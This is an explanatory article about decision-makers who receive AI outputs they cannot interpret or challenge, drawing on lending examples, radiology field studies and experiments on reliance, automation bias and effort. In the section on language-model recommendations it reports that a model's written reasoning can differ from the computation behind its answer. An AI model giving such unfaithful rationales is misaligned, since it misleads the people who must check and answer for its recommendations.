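# How organisations use AI outputs that decision-makers cannot interpret or challenge

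## What does it mean to be given an AI output one cannot interpret or challenge?

Many organisations use artificial intelligence to inform decisions that a person still makes, such as whether to lend, whom to interview, how much stock to order, or whether a shadow on a scan needs a biopsy. This is usually called decision support. An AI system produces an *output*, which may be a score, ranking, classification, forecast, recommendation or drafted analysis. A *decision-maker*, the manager or professional who answers for the result, sees the output and then decides. The system may be a predictive model, which estimates an unknown quantity from recorded data, or a *language model*, the kind of system behind chat assistants, which produces text. With either kind, the decision-maker often cannot find out why the system produced a particular output and has no practical way to dispute it.

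For example, a credit officer at a bank may be reviewing a small business's loan application when her screen shows "decline, risk 0.31". The decision is formally hers, and she must sign it. The screen gives no reasons for the figure, and the bank has no procedure for reporting that it looks wrong. She has met the owner and read the accounts, and on her own judgement she would approve the loan.

Even in so short an output, the number comes from a model, but the word "decline" also depends on how much risk management chose to carry. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes a lending decision as an estimated probability combined with a threshold. The lender approves applicants whose estimated chance of repaying is above the threshold and declines the rest. If 0.31 is the estimated chance of default, the estimated chance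 of repayment is 0.69, and the officer can infer from "decline" only that her bank's threshold is 0.69 or higher. A bank with a threshold of 0.65 would lend to the same business on the same estimate. An officer who does not know her bank's threshold cannot tell whether the application failed narrowly.

### Seeing, interpreting, challenging, acting

The officer can see the output, but to interpret it she has to know why the model gave this business 0.31. She needs an *explanation*, which is a statement or display of why the AI produced a particular output. "Why" is ambiguous here. *Shaping Our Tools* (Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan, 2020), a chapter in a book edited by Kevin Werbach, illustrates this with a model that sorts patients by breast-cancer risk. What led the algorithm to rate a patient high-risk is a different question from what puts the patient at risk. At the bank, the model may have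 produced a worse score because the business is in a district with many past defaults. That explains the score but not why this particular business would stop paying. The officer also wants to know why the output is "decline" rather than "approve", and a list of all 500 inputs would not tell her.

*Transparency* is a broader term that covers any information the user gets about an output or a system, including confidence, sources and known weaknesses. The bank could tell the officer its threshold and the model's error rate on small firms, but she would still have no explanation of the 0.31.

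To *challenge* an output is to test it against other evidence and dispute it, with some chance that the dispute changes the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should sway a lender by its own standards, and all three readily apply to the loan officer's case. The system may hold last year's turnover figure. The business may have just signed a large contract that is missing from the data. Or another model with an equally good record on past loans may put the risk at 0.18, which suggests that the "decline" depends more on an arbitrary choice between models than on anything about the applicant. The officer could discover the old turnover figure without seeing the model's reasoning, as long as she can see which data went in. So a person can sometimes challenge an output that she cannot interpret. The reverse also happens, as when a bank shows her a full list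 of reasons but gives her nowhere to take her objection.

Kluttz and colleagues call the ability to challenge machine predictions contestability, and they argue that professionals need it more than they need transparency or explanation. They want professionals to question predictions during ordinary use of the tool, rather than afterwards through appeals and exception procedures. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) instead defines contestability as information that the subject of a decision (here, the business owner) can use to demand that the decision be revoked. It sets aside cases in which a human authority makes the final decision with a model's input, as the credit officer does. Its distinction between evidence that is enough to trigger a review and evidence that is enough to overturn a decision still applies to her. Her good impression of the owner might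 justify a second look but would rarely justify a reversal.

The credit officer also needs the authority to act on a challenge. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) separate "epistemic access", knowing enough about the situation to act well, from "causal power", being able to make a difference to the outcome. (They also require self-control and suitable intentions, which the officer presumably has.) They warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that does not work. A comments box that nobody at the bank reads would be another. By contrast, the air-traffic controllers in an example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, have deep expertise in their airspace, are responsible for preventing incidents there, and may immediately override or ignore an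 AI recommendation. The credit officer has the responsibility and much of the expertise, but no dependable way to make her disagreement affect the decision.

An *intervention* is any act by which a person rejects, adjusts, stops or redirects an output or the system that produces it. An *override* is a final decision that differs from what the AI recommended. An officer who checks the accounts, questions the score and ends up agreeing with it has challenged the output without overriding it, so a count of overrides would not include her challenge.

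### Where opacity comes from

*Opacity* is the user's practical inability to see why the AI produced a particular output. Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), described three sources of it: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the complexity and scale of machine-learning algorithms. Any of them could apply at the bank. The firm that sold the model may keep its formula a trade secret. The officer may have no statistical training and be unable to understand a table of coefficients. Or the model may combine so many inputs in so many layers that even its developers cannot explain why it produced a given result.

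The remedy depends on whether people cannot interpret an output because of secrecy, complexity or their own lack of training. A better contract with the vendor can end secrecy but does not make a complex model easier to understand. Training helps a user who cannot read a model that is in principle readable. Kluttz and colleagues note that some models, such as logistic regression and shallow decision trees, are easier to understand than neural networks. But if a bank shows its officer only the output of a logistic regression, the officer can interpret it no better than the output of a neural network. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) point out in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* that even if all the data and logic behind an output became accessible, people with limited time and attention might still not understand it.

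Lebovitz and colleagues also distinguish between not knowing the reasoning behind one result and being unable to evaluate the tool as a whole. A person evaluates the tool by examining its method, its training and validation data, and its measured performance. The officer might not know why this business scored 0.31 but still know that about three in ten past applicants with scores near 0.3 defaulted. That would help her decide how much weight the scores deserve in general, but it would not help her notice that this applicant is an exception. She might also have a list of reasons for this score without knowing how often the model errs.

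### Who decides when the system has already sorted the options

Managers often describe a tool like the credit officer's as *augmentation*. Raisch and Krakowski (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, define augmentation as people collaborating closely with machines on a task, and *automation* as machines taking the task over. They argue that the two do not stay separate in management. At JP Morgan Chase, for example, experienced HR managers worked with an AI system for a year to find reliable predictors of candidates' job performance and remove biased ones. The bank then chose to automate the assessment. The credit officer's bank could automate its credit decisions without anyone choosing to, if the officer signs whatever appears on the screen.

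Economists had a vocabulary for this well before AI entered the office. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model a superior learns enough to judge the available projects with probability E, and her subordinate does so with probability e. When she is informed, she picks the project she prefers. When she is not informed and he is, she approves his proposal. Her expected payoff is

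E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E),

where B is what her own preferred project would bring, α (above 0 and at most 1) measures how well his preferred project serves her, and g(E) is the cost of informing herself. The subordinate therefore controls the decision with probability (1 − E)·e, although he has no formal authority at all. Put the scoring system in his place. If the officer has time to investigate one application in ten, and the system always produces a recommendation, its output settles nine decisions in ten.

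Rubber-stamping is a sensible choice in Aghion and Tirole's model. A poorly informed superior approves the proposal because she might pick something worse, and overload and urgency make her poorly informed more often. The analogy is imperfect, since a subordinate has interests of his own and a scoring model has none. For a scoring model, α has to stand for how well the objective its developers chose fits the bank's. Aghion and Tirole also call information "hard" if the recipient can verify it and "soft" if she cannot, which makes it a mere suggestion. A score of 0.31 on its own is soft because the officer cannot verify it, though the way it appears on screen makes it look hard.

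Looking at only one of the officer's files also understates the system's influence. Suppose she opens forty applications in the morning. Software has sorted them by risk, picked the documents that appear in each summary and preselected "confirm decline" for the bottom thirty. She can reverse any of those declines, but she cannot weigh a document she never saw and may not know exists. Tony Bader, a company executive writing in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), observes that a final signature shows who was accountable but not who shaped the decision. In the World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026), Alexandra Dobra-Kiel writes that people working on strategy can stay in the "approval loop" while dropping out of the "framing loop", so that they test three options rigorously but never ask whether those were the right three.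 Both are opinion articles that describe a risk without measuring how common it is.

Writing about research teams in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) hold that human approval is substantive only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override or escalate. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) adds organisational features that an outsider could look up, such as whether outputs go to the front-line worker or to a supervisor, and whether the firm has a protocol for disagreements between staff and AI. The credit officer's bank would do badly on most of these criteria.

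### Scores without reasons, and reasons of uncertain origin

Suppose the bank now replaces the score with a language model. The model processes the same file and produces a page of prose that recommends declining the loan, citing thin margins, weak cash reserves and dependence on one customer. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) distinguishes a prediction, which is an input to someone's judgement, from a language model's recommendation, which is a proposed action that comes with a rationale. Park argues that once such proposals become routine and suit a busy manager's schedule, decision support starts to function as delegated judgement.

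The officer is better off in one respect, because she can check the margins against the accounts, whereas the 0.31 score gave her nothing to check. But those considerations may not be what produced the recommendation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's written reasoning can differ from the computation behind its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's actual process. With the bare score, the officer at least knew that she had no reasons. A fluent page can keep her from noticing this, and if she refutes one of its arguments, she may not have addressed whatever drove the result.

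According to Park, commercial language models add a further complication because the vendor's training limits which recommendations they will produce. The bank can adjust its prompts and procedures but cannot undo that training. The officer is then responsible for a decision even though the vendor has partly set the range of options.

### Two opposite responses

*Appropriate reliance* means following the AI when it is right and one's own judgement is wrong, and keeping one's own judgement when the reverse holds. *Over-reliance* is following wrong outputs, and *under-reliance* is rejecting right ones. For an officer who would have lent had she never seen the score, the possibilities are these:

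| | She signs the decline | She approves the loan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The business would have defaulted | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| The business would have repaid | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance, by override |

Sorting cases by outcome is crude when the output is a probability. If a 0.31 probability of default is accurate, 69 of every 100 such businesses repay, so one repaid loan does not prove the estimate wrong. The officer also lacks *outcome feedback*, which means learning afterwards what the correct answer was in each case. When she declines a loan, nobody finds out whether the business would have repaid it. But when she unwisely overrides the estimate and approves a loan, the bank records the default.

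Organisations that adopt such tools usually hope for *human-AI synergy*, where a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. That requires the officer to tell good outputs from bad ones at least some of the time. Lebovitz and colleagues use the term *AI interrogation practices* for the work experts do to relate an AI's claim to their own knowledge, but the officer has very little to examine in this way.

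She might reasonably learn to ignore the number, since a number she cannot examine gives her no reason to abandon a judgement she can defend. She might also reasonably learn to accept it, because she has no grounds for opposing it and signing is quicker and safer. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper on automation in general, called overreliance "misuse" and underuse "disuse", and Lebovitz and colleagues found both habits among radiologists at a single hospital. Opacity alone cannot explain why one person ignores an output and another signs it unread, because the output is opaque to both.

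## Why does AI enter decisions less than organisations expect?

Most organisations now use AI somewhere, but most do not yet credit it with any profit. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. The share who said their organisation was scaling AI across the enterprise had grown from 38% to 44% in a year, but the share who said AI had contributed to operating profit had barely changed, at 37%. About half of those who used AI in their own work said it helped them make better decisions. They were judging their own decisions, and 654 of the roughly 1,500 who answered held C-level posts, such as chief executive.

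Many employees use AI, but few use it every day. Gallup's workplace tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a separate US survey from May 2026, in which 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work, but it accounted for only 6.3% of total working hours.

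Survey figures on AI use cannot show how often AI changes a decision. A manager who has a chatbot tidy her emails every morning is a daily user, even if she makes every decision without it. A credit officer who sees a risk score on every file may tell a pollster that she does not use AI. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in mental effort. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* also reports benefits mainly in individual tasks.

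Profit is an even less direct measure of whether AI changes decisions. AI could improve a bank's lending decisions but cost as much to run as the bank gains from them, and about 20% of McKinsey's respondents said that running costs had limited their use of AI. Even respondents who saw no effect on company-wide profit reported financial effects in particular business functions. To find out whether an output changed a decision, a researcher has to know what the decision-maker thought before seeing the output.

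### Three departments at one hospital

Lebovitz and colleagues could observe this at Urbanside, their name for a teaching hospital in a major US city. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours watching 40 radiologists in chest, breast and paediatric imaging. They took notes on more than 1,000 cases and held 33 interviews. Each department had a neural-network tool that gave no reasons for its results. Published research put each tool's performance close to that of radiologists. In all three departments, the radiologist formed a judgement before looking at the AI's result, so the observers could see whether she changed her mind.

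Radiologists in all three departments opened the tool's results, so a log of clicks would have shown high use in each. In most cases the result differed from the radiologist's first view. Radiologists could not ask the tool why it disagreed, as they could with a colleague, and the additional opinion left them less certain than before. Dr. C, a breast radiologist, said "They all look identical to me" when she compared the specks of calcium the tool had marked with those it had not.

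Chest radiologists used an AI tool to help find lung nodules, small white circles that may be cancerous, on CT scans that can show hundreds of similar circles of normal tissue or bone. The tool often circled places the radiologist had not picked out. She would then zoom in on the spot, scroll through the surrounding tissue, change the contrast and compare earlier scans of the same patient. Lebovitz and colleagues describe these checks as AI interrogation practices. The checks did not show her why the tool had circled the spot, but they helped her decide whether it was a nodule, which was what she needed to know. Dr. T rejected one of three circles he had not expected and added the other two to his findings. Dr. F dismissed two circles after recognising them as bits of bone. When a technical fault kept the results from loading, Dr. V messaged and then phoned the technician, and set the case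 aside while she waited.

Breast radiologists made much less use of a similar kind of output. Each evaluated over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on the average case. Their tool mostly marked places they had already judged normal, which they glanced at and dismissed as false positives. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," said Dr. L. They also disregarded the tool when it did not mark a spot that worried them, because, as Dr. I explained, they could not call off a biopsy on that basis. Lebovitz and colleagues add that in 2003 the US government required insurers to reimburse such tools for breast screening, which led many imaging centres to buy them. A hospital could therefore own one even if its radiologists had not found it useful.

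The paediatric radiologists' case is odder because they had welcomed their tool. They estimate a child's skeletal age by comparing a single hand X-ray with textbook images of normal development at one-year intervals. They considered this simple pattern recognition that suited a computer. The software filled in the draft report with an age and a verdict of normal or abnormal. Its age roughly matched the radiologist's in about a third of cases. It also gave ages such as 6 years 4 months, a precision that nobody could get from the textbook's one-year intervals. Dr. D judged one boy to be between 8 and 9, then saw that the tool's estimate was close to 10. She rechecked the X-ray and textbook, found nothing new and kept her estimate.

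Published studies had found that this tool matched paediatric radiologists' verdicts of normal or abnormal in over 95% of test cases. The tool and a radiologist could still often disagree about age, because two estimates a year apart can both fall within the normal range. Some of the disagreements that troubled the radiologists may therefore not have affected treatment. Dr. D and a colleague also argued over whether the tool used the wrist bones, which some radiologists trust less than the fingers. Lebovitz and colleagues learned from published papers that the algorithm could produce a map of the areas that mattered most to a result, but Urbanside had not installed that feature.

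| | Lung | Breast | Bone age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty before seeing the AI result | High | High, above all about whether a finding was malignant | Low |
| Evidence for re-checking | CT slices at two thicknesses, adjustable contrast, earlier scans | Eight mammogram views, earlier images, health records, sometimes ultrasound | One X-ray and a textbook |
| Time | Heavy workload, but radiologists willingly spent extra time | Under three minutes a case | Seven or eight such cases in a day, among 40 to 50 others |
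| Perceived value of the tool | High: it found nodules they had missed | Low, except for some in very dense tissue | Welcome in principle, hard to judge in use |
| Effect on final judgements | Regular | Rare | Rare |

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to interrogate an output if it can reduce their uncertainty, if they have time, and if they have rich evidence to check it against. The breast radiologists had plenty of evidence but lacked the time to use it. The paediatric radiologists already felt fairly sure and had little further evidence to consult. Because the three departments differ in several ways at once, it is impossible to tell how much each condition matters, and the researchers give a time per case only for breast imaging. They found no significant differences in attitude between the departments, so they can rule out the explanation that the chest radiologists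 liked AI more. Senior and junior radiologists also used the tools in similar ways.

Radiologists consult a colleague when they are in particular doubt, but the AI tools gave an opinion on every case, so radiologists also spent time on disagreements in cases that had seemed simple. Vendors tend to sell such tools on efficiency. Lebovitz and colleagues warn that managers who believe those promises may cut the time allowed per judgement, which would leave less time to interrogate the AI's opinions.

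The study does not show that the chest department used its tool well and the other two wasted theirs, because the researchers did not have long-term health outcomes for the patients. In one case, a breast radiologist called a patient back because of a lesion that the tool had not marked. A week later, Dr. L looked at new images and judged the area benign, as the tool's result had implied. If the first radiologist had relied on the tool, the patient might have been spared a second visit, but Dr. L's judgement could also have been mistaken. The chest radiologists may also have added some false nodules to their reports.

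### Aversion, or too little weight

Psychologists had named the rejection of good algorithmic advice "algorithm aversion" well before researchers observed Urbanside's radiologists using AI tools. The usual reference is a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) cites it for the finding that people may overreact to a single poor recommendation from an algorithm. On this account, a breast radiologist who remembers one absurd mark from an AI tool will discount its later marks.

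Evidence from hospitals that have used AI for years suggests that reluctance to rely on it is not a fixed trait. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists across 117,063 scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Their AI tool reported either a clot or no clot. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. If each visible mistake had made them warier, rejections should have risen as mistakes accumulated. The decline does not prove that their judgement improved, because the study could not establish whether they had learned from seeing which flagged patients really had clots or had got into the habit of deferring to the tool. After five years, some radiologists still rejected half of the flagged clots, while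 others accepted nearly all of them.

People can also give an output too little weight without disliking it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists assess cases with and without AI predictions, and with and without contextual information about the patient. According to Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 227 radiologists took part and the images were chest X-rays. Contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but AI predictions did not, on average. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors in how the radiologists revised their beliefs, and report the same result in a version of the paper dated August 2026.

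The first error was to underweight the prediction, a habit that researchers call automation neglect. A standard way to express it uses odds:

log(odds after) = log(odds before) + b · log(L)

Here L is how many times more likely the AI's output is when the disease is present than when it is absent, and b is the weight the person gives that output. If the AI's evidence is independent of the person's own, b should be 1. Suppose, for illustration, that a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI then gives an output with L = 6. With full weight, the odds become 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. With b = 0.5, they become about 2.4 to 4, or 38%. If she treats any patient whose probability of disease is above 50%, the output changes her decision in the first case but not in the second. A person who neglects AI in this way still takes account of the output, but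 often not enough to act differently.

The second error was that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as statistically independent of their own information. The two are rarely independent, because both draw on the same X-ray. If the same shadow influences both, the model's agreement partly repeats evidence the radiologist already has, and a radiologist who counts it as new becomes too confident. The two errors can therefore have opposite effects, and telling radiologists to trust the AI more would address only the first.

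*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment, in a different setting, on how people change their beliefs after an AI recommendation. Its estimates, like those of Agarwal and colleagues, indicate that people give AI advice too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, a hospital should send each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) publicised a related editorial, in which Pranav Rajpurkar, who also worked on the radiology experiment, and the physician-scientist Eric Topol called for a clear separation of roles between AI systems and radiologists. Rajpurkar described the field as "stuck between distrust and dependence".

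### Looking dependent on the machine

People may not want to be seen following an AI's advice even when they know it is probably right. Almog tested this by hiring 450 US freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories such as bicycle and oven. After each answer, the worker saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it if it differed. Almog told all the workers that the AI was right 85% of the time and that it might miss images that looked easy to people. An HR specialist then scored the workers, and the scores affected who would get a second job at double the pay.

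For a third of the workers, the specialist saw only their final accuracy. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The workers knew this in advance, and they also knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be at the same AI-assisted task.

| | Reliance private | Reliance visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
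| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose reliance was visible took about two seconds longer over their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They also refused the AI more often, but the extra refusals were about as well judged as random ones. Almog simulated workers in the private group refusing a random 14% of the recommendations they had accepted. Their average gain from the AI fell from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, almost exactly the visible group's gain of 20.3 points.

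A small model in the paper explains the loss. Let κ be the probability that the AI is right and p the worker's confidence in her own answer. If only accuracy counts, she should switch to the AI's answer whenever p is below κ. If she expects a penalty for relying on the AI, worth λ in units of accuracy, she switches only when p is below κ − λ. With κ at 0.85 and λ at 0.10, a worker who is 80% sure of her answer keeps it, although switching would raise her chance of being right by five percentage points. In a workplace that rewards people for using AI, λ is negative, and accuracy also falls because workers adopt recommendations that they had good reason to refuse.

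The workers had reason to expect a penalty. Almog later asked some of them to score other workers' profiles and paid them partly according to how accurate a matched worker was. They still gave profiles lower scores for relying on AI, and adopting three recommendations lowered a score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Workers seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves. When they could choose one trait for an employer's public feedback, 25.8% of the visible group, who expected the feedback to mention their AI use, chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 11.9% of the private group. Telling workers that the HR specialist already knew of their strong record did not help.

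Visibility explains only part of the under-use in this experiment. A worker who accepted every recommendation would have been right about 85% of the time, but the private group was right only 79.1% of the time, about six points lower, even with nobody watching. Making reliance visible lowered accuracy by a further 2.7 points. The experiment used blurred pictures on a freelance site, so its results may not apply to a hospital or a bank, although Almog cites a study by Yang and colleagues (2025) in which physicians thought that peers who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills. Opacity may make the embarrassment worse, though Almog did not test this. Someone who has to defend adopting an unexplained output can cite only the tool, whereas the chest radiologists could point to something on the scan.

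### Outputs that do not fit the work

Some tools go unused because they do not suit the job. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees. Among those whose organisations made AI available, 88% of the people who strongly agreed that it integrated well with their systems and processes used it at least a few times a week, compared with 55% of everyone else. The gap was similar for manager support: 78% of people who strongly agreed that their manager actively supported AI use used it that often, compared with 44% of those who did not.

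These are correlations, and the causation could run either way, since someone who uses a tool every day will probably find ways to make it fit. The survey also covers AI tools in general, including those for writing and planning, so it gives only indirect evidence about decision support. Of the non-users who had AI available, 46% said they did not use it because they preferred to keep working as they did, 43% because they had ethical objections and 39% because they did not believe it could help with their work. Among infrequent users, only 22% doubted that it could help. Better explanations of individual outputs would do little to increase use among people who object to AI on principle or have no task for it.

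An AI tool can fit a decision poorly because of something as small as a unit of measurement. The bone-age tool gave its answer in years and months, but the radiologists worked in whole years and could not relate that answer to their own method. Timing also matters. At Urbanside, the result came after the radiologist had reached a view, so using it meant reopening a question she had just settled. The blood-clot tool that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied acts earlier. When it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert with a preview of the suspicious region. This changes which patient she attends to first, even if AI does not change her diagnosis.

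A tool may also lack information that the decision-maker has, such as the credit officer's knowledge of a newly signed contract. She cannot tell whether the contract would have changed the score, so she may reasonably disregard the score.

### When is it right to ignore the output?

Professionals who disregard AI often say that the tool is usually wrong when it disagrees with them. This can be true even of an accurate tool, if what it looks for is rare. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite pooled results showing that AI models for pulmonary embolism catch 88% of clots and correctly clear 86% of scans without one. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 scanned patients have a clot. The AI flags 88 of them, but it also flags 14% of the 900 patients without a clot, which is 126 people. Only 41% of the 214 flags are right, so a radiologist could reject more than half of them without making a mistake.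 For a rarer disease, the proportion of false alarms is higher still. The breast radiologists who dismissed most of the tool's marks may have been responding sensibly to frequent false alarms, though radiologists who habitually dismiss marks at a glance will also miss some of the real ones.

The two kinds of error also differ in how much harm they do. If an AI tool classifies a spot that worries a radiologist as harmless, she risks an unnecessary test by ignoring the result and a missed cancer by accepting it. She may want much stronger evidence to drop a concern than to add one. And when a task is easy, an additional opinion adds little for the time it takes.

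Sound judgement may explain much of the non-use at Urbanside, but it cannot explain the results of two studies in which researchers knew the right answers. The workers in Almog's study knew how accurate the AI was and had only their own pay and prospects at stake, yet they lost accuracy by refusing its help too often. None of them was more accurate alone than the AI, and all of them gained from using it. Agarwal and colleagues likewise attribute the missing gains in their experiment to errors in the radiologists' reasoning.

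People who check an AI output carefully and people who barely look at it can reject it equally often, so the two are hard to tell apart in ordinary work. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues measured how often each radiologist hovered the cursor over the AI's alerts. Those who hovered over about 26% of alerts agreed with 91% of the clots that the AI flagged. Agreement was 81% both among those who hovered over only 8% of alerts and among those who hovered over 45%. The researchers suggest that the 8% group was bypassing the AI and the 45% group was actively vetting it.

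Even follow-up scans do not settle whether the radiologist or the AI was right. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice and the patient was scanned again within 30 days, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot.

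## Why do people accept outputs they have not checked?

A credit officer who signs every "decline" without opening the file may be doing what her job rewards. Suppose the bank's system recommends the wrong decision on 5% of applications and each mistake costs the bank $10,000. Suppose also that twenty minutes with the accounts would let her catch 60% of the mistakes. Checking a file then saves the bank 0.05 × 0.6 × $10,000, or $300 on average, far more than twenty minutes of her time costs. In general, the bank should want her to check whenever

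e · d · L > c,

where e is the chance that the output is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss if nobody catches it, and c the cost of checking.

The officer's own incentive to check is weaker. She bears all of c, because checking delays her other files, but little of L, because a mistaken decline goes unnoticed. With these numbers, 97 of every 100 checks change nothing, so she comes to see checking as pointless. Opacity weakens her incentive further. Without reasons to test, she must rebuild the case from the accounts, which raises c and may lower d.

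Agreeing with the system is also easier to defend than overriding it. If a loan officer approves a loan against the score and the business defaults, the file shows that she overrode a warning, whereas if she signs a mistaken decline, it shows that she followed procedure. The freelancers in Almog's experiment had the opposite worry, because their evaluator could see how often they relied on the AI. Which worry prevails presumably depends on what the employer records and punishes.

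A rational officer may still accept outputs without checking them. *Delegation and Verification under AI*, a theoretical paper, models a worker with no psychological bias who still delegates too much and checks too little from her institution's point of view. In that model, tiny differences in people's ability to verify can produce sharply different behaviour. The inequality above suggests why this happens. Two officers with almost the same d can fall on either side of the point where checking becomes worthwhile, so one checks every file and the other checks none.

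### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of looking at the evidence oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied it with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* People with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse at monitoring than people with no aid. They made errors of omission, missing events that the aid had failed to announce, and errors of commission, following the aid's advice even when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it. A credit officer makes an error of omission if she overlooks a doubtful loan because the system raised no warning, and an error of commission if she follows the system's recommendation to decline a loan when the accounts in front of her contradict it.

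Someone who skips a check of a reliable system because it would take too much time or effort is not necessarily biased. But some people in the flight simulator followed the aid even though their instruments showed contrary evidence that took almost no effort to check. An observer who sees only that someone accepted an output cannot distinguish between these two cases.

### Can a better AI make people try less?

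If people check less as an output becomes more reliable, improving the AI could in principle make decisions worse. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, models how this could happen. A recruiter sees an AI's signal about a candidate and can either follow it or make the effort to find out the truth. She makes the effort only if the signal leaves her unsure enough. Suppose she minds the effort as much as a 10% chance of being wrong. If the AI is right 85% of the time, she checks every candidate and gets all of them right. If it is right 92% of the time, she checks nobody and gets 92% right. The better AI leaves her slightly better off because she saves the effort, but her employer gets worse decisions.

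Dell'Acqua tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters, who were paid an average of about $40 an hour plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 applicants for a software engineering job solely on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that had tested each person's mathematics, so the right answers were known. Recruiters clicked buttons to reveal parts of each application, and the platform recorded their clicks and time. They judged four applicants alone and then eight with their assigned AI, learning after each decision whether it was correct. The main test was the remaining 32 applicants, for whom they received no feedback.

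Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AI systems, and told them how accurate their system was. The figure below for each system is the average of the group without AI plus the system's estimated effect. The figures cover the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

| | No AI | AI right about 75% of the time | AI right about 85% of the time | AI almost always right |
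| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

The paper's main claim is that recruiters did better with the 75% system than with the 85% one. The share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The difference comes close to conventional significance only when the score also counts how confident the recruiters were (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

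The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% system spent ten seconds more per application than those with no AI, while those with the 85% system spent only 1.4 seconds less, which is within the noise. The evidence that a visibly fallible AI made people look harder is therefore stronger than the evidence that a good one made them look less. Clicks did not differ significantly. The benefit of the weaker AI came mainly from more experienced recruiters. They gained less than novices from the nearly perfect system because they kept departing from it.

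Retellings have overstated the result. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in his book *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. Dell'Acqua's estimates put the recruiters with high-quality AI about two points above those with no AI, though that gap is not significant either.

Collins's more basic objection is that the recruiters who used the better system relied on it too little. Accepting every recommendation would have made them right about 85% of the time, but they departed from it in about a quarter of cases and were right about 74% of the time. Collins would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. Collins also doubts that the difference between the two systems would replicate, partly because the instructions varied in wording as well as in accuracy. One group read that its AI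 had made "a few mistakes", and the other read "some mistakes".

Dell'Acqua's model assumes that a recruiter who makes the effort always finds the right answer, but in the experiment, unaided recruiters were right only 72% of the time. Dell'Acqua proves that distrust of algorithms improves decisions in the model because it leads to more checking, but acknowledges that this result depends on the same assumption. If the person checking is less accurate than the system, extra effort may only produce more mistaken overrides.

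### Long answers with something missing

A plan or draft from a language model may be wrong because it leaves something out. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to list the steps for organising four events, such as a staff retreat and a camping trip. Participants could use advice from GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, but each piece of advice was missing one key step, which the researchers had removed. The researchers warned participants that such systems make mistakes, and offered $10 for the most complete plan for each event.

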